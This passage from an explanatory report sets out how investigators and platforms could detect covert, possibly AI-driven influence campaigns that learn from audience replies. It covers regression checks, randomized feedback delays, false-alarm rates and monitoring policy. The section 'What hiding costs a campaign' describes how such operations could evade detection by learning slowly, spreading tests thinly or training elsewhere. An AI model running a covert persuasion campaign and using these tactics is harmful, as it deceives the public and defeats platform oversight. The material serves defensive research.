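A small p-value indicates that the later share was correlated with the earlier reward, but the reward may not have caused it. For example, after the lorry hit the cyclist, residents became more likely to reply to posts about danger, and everyone became more likely to write them.

One check is whether next week's reply rate predicts this week's share. It shouldn't, because a campaign can't react to replies it hasn't received. If it predicts the share about as well as last week's rate does, a news story or a slow trend is probably driving both the replies and the share.

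The investigator can also use chance variation in reply rates. If posts about danger have a true reply rate of 12%, the observed rate among 1,050 posts will often be a point higher or lower by chance. An operator who follows the weekly count will follow these swings too. To isolate them, the investigator can subtract the reply rate that residents' posts about danger received in the same week. If the campaign's later share follows the difference, the news is a poor explanation, because it should have raised replies to both groups. This check is a proposal, and it would need many weeks of data because, with b at 2, a chance swing of one point would move the share by only two points.

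### People also learn from likes

The main objection to this approach is that genuine users also respond to feedback. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) studied over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. On all four sites, past likes helped predict how long people would wait before posting again, even after the researchers accounted for past waiting times.

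The team then compared a model of a user who learns from likes with one of a user who posts at a steady average rate. The learning model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better. Gaps between posts were about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when likes had recently been plentiful. To test whether likes caused the change, the team had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and raised or lowered the number of likes halfway through. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce.

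*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied what people post, rather than when, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Software labeled each tweet for moral outrage, and a regression much like the one above related people's outrage each day to the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. It adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, people expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day.

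Brady and colleagues say the tweets alone can't establish cause, so they also ran two experiments with 240 participants in total. In one, participants chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one 30 times. Outrage usually earned more likes, and participants chose it more often as the trials went on.

A positive b is therefore not evidence of a covert operation, but its size is more informative. In the worked example, use of the danger argument rose by 16%, from 50% of posts to 58%. If ordinary residents responded as Twitter users did to a doubling of feedback, their use of it would have risen from 50% to about 51%. But some people may respond much more strongly than the average, and the Twitter study measured how much outrage users expressed, not how often they used a particular argument. The best baseline for the campaign's b is the b from fitting the same model to genuine residents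 in the same debate.

Those residents' accounts should be about as old as the suspected accounts. Brady and colleagues found that feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, and a randomized experiment on Reddit found the strongest effects among newer members. A network of new accounts might therefore look unusually responsive beside ten-year-old accounts, even if its members were honest newcomers.

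Research disagrees about whether rewarded people repeat themselves. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* describes the Reddit experiment, in which researchers anonymously gave Reddit Gold, a paid award, to randomly chosen posts by 905 users. The recipients' later posts became more similar to the ones that received the award. An early summary, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), reports the same result with three measures of text similarity.

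But Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, found a slight shift the other way. They matched Reddit users who had written a highly upvoted post with similar users who hadn't. The upvoted users posted 2.24% more per day afterward, and their posts were 0.34% less similar to the successful one than they would otherwise have been. The award experiment is better evidence of cause because it assigned awards at random, though a rare paid award may affect people differently from ordinary upvotes. Neither study suggests that ordinary users' posts typically converge quickly on whatever earned the most upvotes, as a campaign's posts might.

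### What might set a machine-run operation apart

A single resident learns mainly from replies to their own posts, while an operation can pool the results from all its accounts. In the invented campaign's first week, each account wrote about five posts on danger, with a reply rate of 12%, and five on fairness, with a reply rate of 6%. At those rates, an account's danger posts would get more replies than its fairness posts only 37% of the time. The two would tie in almost half of cases, usually because neither had drawn many replies. If nearly all 200 accounts shift toward danger the following week, most of them can't have learned to do so from their own posts.

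To test whether accounts also respond to each other's results, the investigator can add a term to the regression for the reward that *other* accounts in the group earned with the same argument. People copy popular posts they have seen, so small successes are more useful for this test than viral ones. Someone outside the operation wouldn't notice that posts naming a street drew six replies instead of three, but an operator tracking replies would. A platform can also check whether each account had viewed the successful posts before it changed.

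Human teams can pool their results too. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) analyzed data on Russian interference and on COVID-19, both from before operators had today's language models. Pairs of coordinated accounts influenced each other more than other pairs did, and their influence faded faster. The study inferred this influence from the accounts' activity and didn't test whether rewards caused the influence.

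Simultaneous switches have similar limits as evidence. A shared prompt may cause them, but so could a manager sending new instructions to paid writers or a residents' association using its mailing list.

Continued trials of losing messages are more distinctive. Under the epsilon-greedy rule described earlier, the invented campaign would keep publishing 105 posts a week on each weak argument. Residents who believe an unpopular argument also keep making it, but the same few people will tend to write most of those posts. If software instead assigned the 105 posts at random across 200 accounts, about 59% of the accounts should post the argument zero times in a given week, 31% once and 10% more than once. The accounts that post it should also change from week to week. A human team using ordinary testing software would leave the same pattern, so the pattern is evidence that software chose the messages,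 but not that a language model wrote them.

Speed may be the hardest of these marks for people to match. If the mix across 200 accounts shifts within minutes of a small change in the counts, at any hour, people are probably not adjusting it by hand. But slow changes are poor evidence of human control, because an operator can set software to update the mix only once a week.

| Mark | Would genuine users share it? | Would a well-run human team share it? |
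|---|---|---|
| An account changes after a different account succeeds | Yes, if they saw the successful post | Yes, if the team pools its results |
| Many accounts switch at once | After major news or a group appeal | Yes, on a manager's instruction |
| Losing messages continue at a low, scattered rate | Rarely, since the same people tend to repeat them | Yes, if it uses testing software |
| The mix changes within minutes, day and night | Unlikely across a whole group | Only with software or several shifts of staff |

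An investigator who finds pooled learning but no sign of machine speed has good evidence that the operation is learning, but should leave open who or what is doing the learning.

### Working backward from behavior to goals

The tests so far check whether the accounts followed a suspected reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates what rewards would explain the accounts' behavior. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) used this method to compare 342 "troll" accounts with 1,981 other Twitter users. The troll accounts came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, where paid staff posed as ordinary people during the 2016 American election.

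The input was a chronological list of events for each account. At every step, the account had just been reposted, had just received a reply or mention, or had received nothing. It then posted something new, reposted someone else, replied or did nothing. The method scored each of the twelve combinations of situation and action by how rewarding it seemed to be to that account. A classifier then used these scores to tell the trolls from the other users.

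The classifier's AUC was 0.89. It caught 79.5% of the trolls and cleared 83.2% of the others. At those rates, in a debate with 200 covert accounts and 2,000 honest ones, it would flag about 159 covert accounts and 336 honest ones.

The trolls kept posting new content whatever feedback they received, while other users seemed to care more about being reposted. The method might therefore work best on campaigns that, like these, ignore their audience. A campaign that learned from its audience could look more like an ordinary user.

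Several of its assumptions would also fail for a learning campaign. It estimates one fixed set of rewards for each account, so it can't show a goal changing. Luceri and colleagues modeled every account separately, so their method would miss lessons passed from one account to another. The input also leaves out what the posts said, so a campaign could change all its arguments without changing the list of events.

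Inverse contextual bandits deal with one of these problems by estimating how a decision-maker's beliefs changed over time. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applies the method to American liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020. The input was which patients were waiting when each organ became available and which patient received it. Without data on how well the transplants went, the method estimated how much weight doctors gave to eight features, such as the patient's age and blood test results.

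The weight on two of the blood tests rose in the 2000s, after a new scoring system that relied on them arrived in 2002. It later fell, then rose again after a rule change in 2015. The method used no information about either event, so the match is encouraging. But the dates match new official guidance, and the analysis doesn't show that doctors were reacting to their own patients' results. Anyone investigating a covert campaign would face the same problem, because a similar curve could reflect new orders from a client instead of the audience's responses.

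Hüyük and colleagues also tested two versions of the method on simulated learners whose true beliefs they knew. One version assumes the learner updates its beliefs gradually by a standard statistical rule, and the other assumes only that beliefs tend to change smoothly.

| Simulated learner | Error if all features get equal weight | Error with the standard learning rule | Error with the flexible version |
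|---|---|---|---|
| Updates gradually from results | 0.395 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Learns everything in one jump | 0.238 | 0.234 | 0.150 |

The standard rule worked well when the learner followed it. When the learner changed in one jump, as a retrained model might, the rule was hardly better than giving every feature equal weight. An investigator rarely knows which rule a campaign uses, so the flexible version is the safer choice. A later method, *IBCB* (2024), handles learners that update in batches, so it would suit a case where the operator changes the mix every Monday.

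In a campaign, the context would be the discussion an account joined, and the choice would be the argument it used. Both methods would be difficult to apply because campaigns change the situations they later respond to. Hüyük and colleagues assume that earlier choices don't affect which situations come next. That is true of organs, which arrive regardless of who received the last one, but an inflammatory post can start the dispute that the next account joins. Clients may also change a campaign's goal halfway through.

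An investigator can usually see some of the responses, which makes a simpler test possible. The investigator lists a few rules the campaign might be following, such as keeping a fixed mix of messages, changing the mix with the news, or shifting it toward whatever drew the most replies. The investigator then fits each rule to the first six weeks of data and checks which best predicts the next four. Lindström and colleagues similarly compared learning with not learning as explanations for individual users' behavior, but using this method on covert accounts is still a proposal.

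### Experiments on the feedback itself

Even with good controls, every test above relies on feedback that the investigator didn't choose. *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) cites earlier work showing that observational studies can greatly overestimate how much people affect one another. A platform can avoid this problem by randomizing the feedback an account sees. The news can't affect random assignment, so if the account's messages change with the assigned feedback, the feedback caused the change.

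Researchers and platforms have run many such experiments on ordinary users. *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) studied 12,182 people on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Randomly chosen users each received one anonymous upvote on a recent answer. The upvote made them about 15% more likely to write another answer, and the effect lasted at least four months.

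Facebook has run larger experiments. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the company showed posts by a random 2% of content producers to more of their followers. Those producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19% more. Another method is to encourage other people to respond. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) explains how Facebook could randomly vary that encouragement, then estimate how the extra feedback affected the recipient's posting.

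None of these experiments targeted covert accounts, so this design is a proposal. Suppose a platform suspects that the invented campaign has started to use like counts to choose its arguments. Each week for ten weeks, the platform picks two arguments that have been earning similar numbers of likes. It tosses a coin to choose one, then delays that argument's like counts until after the operator's Monday decision. If the campaign follows the counts, it should shift from the delayed argument toward the other the following week. If it ignores them, it is equally likely to shift either way, and the shifts would match the prediction in at least nine of the ten weeks only about 1% of the time.

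The platform can also use the experiment to check the regression. Suppose the delay lowers the like rate that the operator sees by 4 percentage points, and the argument's share ends up 8 points lower than it would have been without the delay. Each point of feedback then changes the share by 2 points, and a regression that also gave a b of 2 for likes would look trustworthy. If the delay had no effect on the share, the earlier correlation probably came from something other than the feedback, unless the operator had another source of data.

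#### Choosing what to randomize

For a suspected campaign, it is better to delay feedback for randomly chosen arguments or weeks than for randomly chosen accounts. Delaying it for 100 of the 200 accounts and comparing the halves could fail if the operator pools the results. The operator would see fewer likes in total and then change all 200 accounts together, so the two halves would look the same and the platform would wrongly conclude that the campaign wasn't learning. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), on experiments at LinkedIn, explains that standard randomized tests assume that treating one member doesn't affect others, and that measuring effects on people who post breaks this assumption.

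Randomizing accounts can still help test whether they share results. If the platform delays feedback on an argument for a randomly chosen half of the accounts and the other half change as well, the accounts are probably sharing them.

Delaying real feedback is also safer than adding false feedback. Lambert and colleagues cite an experiment in which Reddit posts with artificially inflated upvote counts later attracted more upvotes and replies. Inflating a covert campaign's counts could therefore help it spread. Outside researchers could copy the Stack Overflow design by liking a random selection of posts, but this would carry the same risk.

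Likes and views are easier to delay than replies, since hiding a reply also silences whoever wrote it. The delay has to cover everywhere the operator might see the responses, including the statistics page, the data interface and the public page seen without logging in. Ranking software should still receive the responses without delay, or the test will change how many people see each argument.

The biggest drawback is that the platform has to leave the accounts running, and ten weeks is a long time to tolerate a deceptive campaign before a vote. A platform could limit the accounts' reach in the meantime, but with fewer readers the operator would have less to learn from. A shorter test on many small arguments may be a better compromise. The platform also needs an ethical review. Jiang had approval from a university review board before giving out any upvotes.

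#### Outages and changes in what people can see

Sometimes the platform itself disrupts the feedback. Suppose a fault freezes every like count from Saturday to Tuesday, while posts and comments continue. If the invented campaign learns from likes and normally changes its mix on Monday, it should skip that change and make it after the counts return. Genuine residents' arguments should keep following the news throughout. A pause during one outage is weak evidence, because the operator might have been on holiday, but pauses during several outages at different times would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

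Permanent changes to a platform offer a similar opportunity. Reddit removed its paid awards in September 2023 and introduced new ones in May 2024. An investigator could check whether a campaign's messages followed awards before the removal and stopped afterward. Instagram also lets people hide the like counts on their posts, but the person running the account may still see them.

X made likes private on June 12, 2024, so that other users could no longer see who had liked a post. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compared posts by people whom users might be embarrassed to support, such as extremists and politicians, with posts by actors, singers and gamers. It covered eight weeks before the change and four weeks after, and found no meaningful effect on the number of likes. The study's design is a useful model for studying a sudden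 change in visibility, but it measured how people give likes, not how the recipients react. A campaign that only counted likes would have had little reason to change that week, while one that used the names to work out which kinds of people liked its rivals' posts would have lost that data.

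## False alarms, evasion and how sure a finding can be

The tests so far begin with accounts that somebody already suspects. If a platform ran them on everyone, most of the groups they flagged could be innocent, even if the tests were very accurate, because covert learning campaigns are probably rare.

### Screening a whole platform

In this invented example, a platform has 100,000 clusters of similar accounts, 20 of which are covert campaigns that learn from their audience. The platform's test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. The number of false alarms depends on the test's specificity, the share of innocent clusters it correctly clears.

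| Specificity | Campaigns found | Innocent clusters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16 | About 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 16 | About 100 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 16 | About 10 | 62% |

If each cluster has 50 accounts, automatically removing every flagged cluster at 99% specificity would delete about 50,000 innocent accounts. Having people investigate each flag first would protect those users, but at three working days per flag, it would take about 14 people a year. At 99.99% specificity, one person could check every flag in about four months.

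It is hard to prove that a test is that specific. Even if it flagged none of 30,000 clusters known to be innocent, the platform could be only 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000.

Combining two ordinary tests is usually easier than perfecting one. Suppose the platform flags a cluster only when two tests both flag it, each with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the tests' mistakes are independent, the platform will flag about 10 innocent clusters and still find about 13 of the 20 campaigns. But two tests of the same posts often make the same mistakes, since one news story can change both what honest people write and how many replies they get. If the second test also flags 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 300 innocent clusters remain. Evidence from shared devices or an AI company's logs is less likely to produce the same false alarms as a test of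 the posts.

A flag is also more likely to be correct when there was already a reason for suspicion. Suppose tips from AI companies point to 100 clusters, and 10 of them are learning campaigns. The test with 99% specificity would flag eight of those 10 and about one of the other 90, so about nine flags in ten would be correct.

X's users saw this difference in November 2025, when the platform began showing where accounts were based. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns, had long suspected that Iran controlled certain accounts posing as British citizens. The new data showed that one of them had connected through an Iranian app, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025). Others treated the labels alone as proof. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", but one of these apparently belonged to a man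 who then posted a video of himself among tents in Gaza.

### Organizations that test messages openly

Many of the operations that learn from an audience are honest, and a perfect test for learning would flag them too.

| Who | What might look suspicious | What would help clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Texts that differ in one phrase, followed by more spending on the winner | The ads name the real advertiser |
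| Election campaigns | Many supporters switch to a new message on the same day | The campaign acknowledges the message, and the supporters are real people |
| Charities | Appeals shift toward the stories that raise the most money | The appeals come from the charity's own accounts |
| Creators | Titles and topics follow the number of views | The creator openly runs the accounts |
| Customer-service bots | Thousands of conversations change style after users rate them | The bot identifies itself and its company |

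An investigator also needs evidence of deception to call a learning operation covert, such as a hidden sponsor or accounts that pose as neighbors but share a device. That evidence has to concern the same accounts that did the learning. For example, a party may openly test its emails while a contractor secretly runs fake supporters, and the email tests are not evidence that the fake supporters are learning.

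Finding a real company behind the accounts doesn't clear them either. In two of Anthropic's cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the influence operation alongside its ordinary business. But people who share an AI tool can still be genuine. Schroeder and colleagues point out in their *Science* article that such tools, if people disclose them, could help those who lack time or fluency take part in politics. Members of an immigrants' association who used the same assistant might write much alike.

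In October 2026 Meta apologized for taking down the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement. According to a company spokesman quoted in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026), Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts, and mistook this for bot traffic. A campaign that measures its audience also makes frequent automated requests, so a search for learning campaigns could easily repeat the mistake.

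### People wrongly called bots

The longest dispute over false alarms concerns Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts on how automated they seemed. Many researchers used it to estimate how many bots had joined a debate. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) checked a sample of the accounts that one such study had counted as bots in discussions of vaccines. Of the 121 accounts they could still examine, 116 belonged to humans and showed no sign of automation. The humans included a pediatrician in California, a nurse practitioner in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts were automated but harmless.

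The vaccine study had flagged about 198,000 of 5.1 million accounts as bots. If the sample is representative, about 190,000 of those were human, so almost all the flags were wrong even though Botometer classified roughly 96% of the human accounts correctly.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that estimating the number of bots this way is circular. Researchers have to choose a cutoff score above which an account counts as a bot, but the best cutoff depends on how common bots are, which is what they are trying to find out. An earlier study reported that 9.9% of German parties' followers were bots in 2017. Using the same cutoff in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once.

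Cresci, Yang and colleagues, a group that includes two of Botometer's developers, call this criticism unfair in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They say Gallwitz and Kreil changed their definition of a bot during the study, for example by counting as human accounts that automatically post news headlines. They also object to condemning a whole field after testing one tool, since other methods look for groups of accounts instead of single ones.

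The second objection is fair, but a stricter definition wouldn't explain why 116 accounts showed no visible automation. Another 11 accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before anyone could check them, but even if all of them were bots, only 16 of the 132 flagged accounts would have been automated. Cresci and colleagues themselves recommend always checking some results by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, had also found Botometer's scores imprecise, especially for accounts in languages other than English.

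Labeling a whole network can harm people even when nobody names them. From August 2017 to December 2018, the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that followed more than 600 Twitter accounts it linked to Russian influence. Journalists and politicians often described them as Russian bots. The Alliance says that it never claimed this, that it warned some were real users, and that it didn't review every account individually because it was studying the network as a whole. The warning was in the methodology, but headlines left it out, so it did too little to protect those users. Yoel Roth, a senior Twitter employee, wrote in an internal email that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse" (The Washington Times, 2023).

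Public suspicion isn't a reliable substitute for an investigation. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) collected more than 9 million accusations on Twitter and found that people mostly used the word "bot" to deny that an opponent was human. People who privately looked accounts up on Botometer did somewhat better. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) found that accounts that drew suspicion from many people had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. But the typical account people checked was almost four years old, and only 4.4% were less than about a month old. User reports can help investigators decide what to examine first, but a campaign's opponents can also organize them.

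Mistakes do more damage when nobody can correct them. Meta's AI moderation has deleted accounts in error, and users can often appeal only to more AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Meta's Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about the company's bans, reports Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. Before removing a suspected campaign, a platform should have a person review the evidence and should let the accounts' owners respond to it.

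### What hiding costs a campaign

An operator can make learning harder to detect by learning more slowly, spreading tests thinly or training elsewhere. Each method has drawbacks, but for some operators they are minor.

Learning slowly makes a campaign harder to detect but reduces its gains. Suppose a campaign has two versions of a message, with reply rates of 3% and 2%. An even split gives an average of 2.5%. Moving 90% of posts to the better version raises this to 2.9%, while moving only 55% raises it to 2.55%, an eighth of the gain. But an investigator needs about 64 times (8 squared) as many posts to detect the smaller shift. Slow learning therefore works best for small campaigns that need only small gains. It would do little to hide a campaign that posts 1,000 of these messages a week, since even a shift to 55% would be about three standard errors from an even split in one week's posts.

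Spreading a test across many accounts doesn't reduce the number of responses the operator needs. If the investigator has found all the accounts, pooling their posts reveals the same shift. The tactic works better against an investigator who has found only a few. However, when audiences differ between accounts, the operator's results are noisier.

The most serious gap in detection is that an AI persuader can be trained elsewhere. It can learn useful general skills from public data or simulated audiences, as Meta's ad model and El and Zou's sales model did. But what it learns may not fit the actual audience or may go out of date, as happened with the reward model behind Meta's AI characters.

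An operator who wants a generally persuasive model therefore loses little by training in private, but one who needs to know which local argument is working this week loses much more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that simply instructing a model to use more facts can work about as well as training, so some operators won't need to train at all.

Schroeder and colleagues expect that operators may also train their accounts to imitate the statistical patterns of real movements. They say complete prevention is unrealistic, so defenses should aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. That favors evidence that takes a lot of money or time to fake, such as separate devices and years of believable history for each of 200 accounts.

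### A scale of findings

The claim that a campaign "learns from its audience" could mean anything from a change of topic to a retrained model. Investigators could use the proposed scale below to say exactly what they have found.

| Finding | Minimum evidence | Who could obtain it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | The accounts share rare behavior more than chance would explain, and another kind of record, such as devices or domains, also links them | The platform, or outside researchers in part | Who controls them, and whether they deceive anyone |
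| Testing | Several sets of variants differ in one feature and reach similar audiences, or a test plan exists with evidence that the operator ran it | The platform, a company that holds the plan, or researchers in part | Whether the operator used the results |
| Adapting | The messages change more than those of similar genuine accounts, and news, moderation and model updates don't explain it | The platform, or researchers who collected posts from the start | Why the messages changed |
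| Learning from responses | Later messages follow earlier responses more closely than genuine users' messages do, after accounting for news and reach, and an experiment or the operator's records support this | The platform, or an AI company if the operator uploads results | What did the learning, and whether anyone changed their mind |
| Fine-tuned on responses | Records show that the operator trained a model on the campaign's responses and that the accounts then used it | An AI company that hosted the training, or someone with access to the operator's machines | How much the training helped |

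A campaign can reach one level without reaching the one before it. An operator can adapt to the news without testing anything, and a leaked server might prove fine-tuning before anyone has analyzed any posts. Deception is a separate finding at every level, since Alibaba's system would reach the last level even though it is run openly.

The Malaysian platform's accounts were coordinated, and the Zurich experiment also involved testing. DCWeekly adapted when it switched to AI writing. On the public evidence, none of these operations has reached the last two levels, and neither has Doppelganger, despite its click logs.

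#### Stating confidence

Threat reports often state confidence in words. Anthropic has "high confidence" that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind the "Deadshot" persona. It has "low confidence" that the person who used Claude to recruit Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than one of its own officers. Both judgments are about who was responsible, and high confidence about that shouldn't carry over to a claim that an AI persuader learned from its audience.

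Investigators should therefore state their confidence in each finding separately. For the invented campaign against the congestion charge, they might have high confidence that the 200 accounts are coordinated, moderate confidence that the operator tests messages, and low confidence that it learns from the replies.

Investigators who report "no evidence" should also say whether their data could have shown any. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the French agency's fake news sites, but its records might not have shown such a link. Investigators who find no learning should say how large an effect they could have detected. For example, they could write, "Ten weeks of posts would probably have revealed a shift of eight percentage points, but not two."

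#### Reach is a different question

Anthropic rates the impact of influence operations using the scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which is based on how far an operation spreads. Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. Category Two operations reach several platforms or several communities, but not both, and Category Three operations reach both. Mainstream media amplify Category Four operations, and celebrities or politicians amplify Category Five operations. Category Six operations cause a policy response or other concrete action, or call for violence.

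None of these categories depends on how the operator chose the messages. Anthropic put the pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four, though it did not report that the operation learned from its listeners. The Zurich accounts stayed on Reddit, so they would have rated no higher than Category Two while they were active, even though they were used in a randomized test on real people.

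The Breakout Scale is also better suited to operations that try to go viral than to those that build relationships with a few people, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026). The replacement that the paper proposes accounts for individual conversations and ties within a community. It would measure impact better, but a report would still have to describe the AI's learning separately.

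### Whether to publish detection methods

Detection methods are hard to correct when they are kept secret. Gallwitz and Kreil say that researchers were extremely reluctant to share their lists of supposed bots, and that only one of the teams whose studies they examined provided the raw data. They argue that people should ignore claims about bots that don't include a list of the accounts. But publishing such a list can expose innocent people to harassment, which is why the Alliance for Securing Democracy refused to name the accounts on its dashboard.

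Publishing a detector can also help covert operators evade it. If anyone could submit accounts and see a score, operators could keep revising their accounts until they passed, as the Russian hackers in Anthropic's report did with their malware.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the general method and its error rates, and to let independent reviewers see the accounts under a confidentiality agreement. The investigator can keep the exact cutoffs private while they are in use. Reviewers can also check the claimed error rates, without revealing the cutoffs to operators, by planting artificial campaigns among known genuine accounts in a simulation or a closed test.

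### Whether to require constant monitoring

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms and regulators could require detectors that continuously scan live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits. This could reveal a campaign weeks before an election instead of months after. They doubt voluntary action will be enough, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring platforms revenue. The detectors would check whether accounts are authentic and independent, so nobody would have to judge whether a post was true.

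They also acknowledge that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms, or enforce them with political bias. Monitoring could endanger users too. Anthropic found an Iranian unit that had used Claude to analyze hundreds of thousands of social media posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to watch. A platform's list of coordinated accounts would be very useful to a government like that. Even well-meant transparency measures can put people at risk. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that the disclosure could endanger journalists and activists who have fled their countries.

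Repeated screening also produces more false alarms. The invented test with 99.99% specificity flags about 10 innocent clusters each time it runs. If the platform runs it weekly and it flags different innocent clusters each time, about 520 would be flagged in a year. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm. If the labels relied on the 99% test, more than 98% of the labeled clusters would be innocent.

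The proposal is therefore much stronger as a way to find leads for human investigators than as a basis for automatic removal or public labels. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for handling false positives. An audit should check how many flags investigators confirmed, how many they reversed and how long wrongly flagged users waited for a reversal.

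Such a system would mainly find coordination, the first level on the scale. To test for learning as well, platforms would have to keep deleted posts, old view counts and records of who checked which statistics. Keeping these for everyone would seriously intrude on privacy, so platforms should preserve them only for clusters that an investigator already has good reason to suspect. Records of the campaign's earliest tests may then be gone by the time anyone starts looking.
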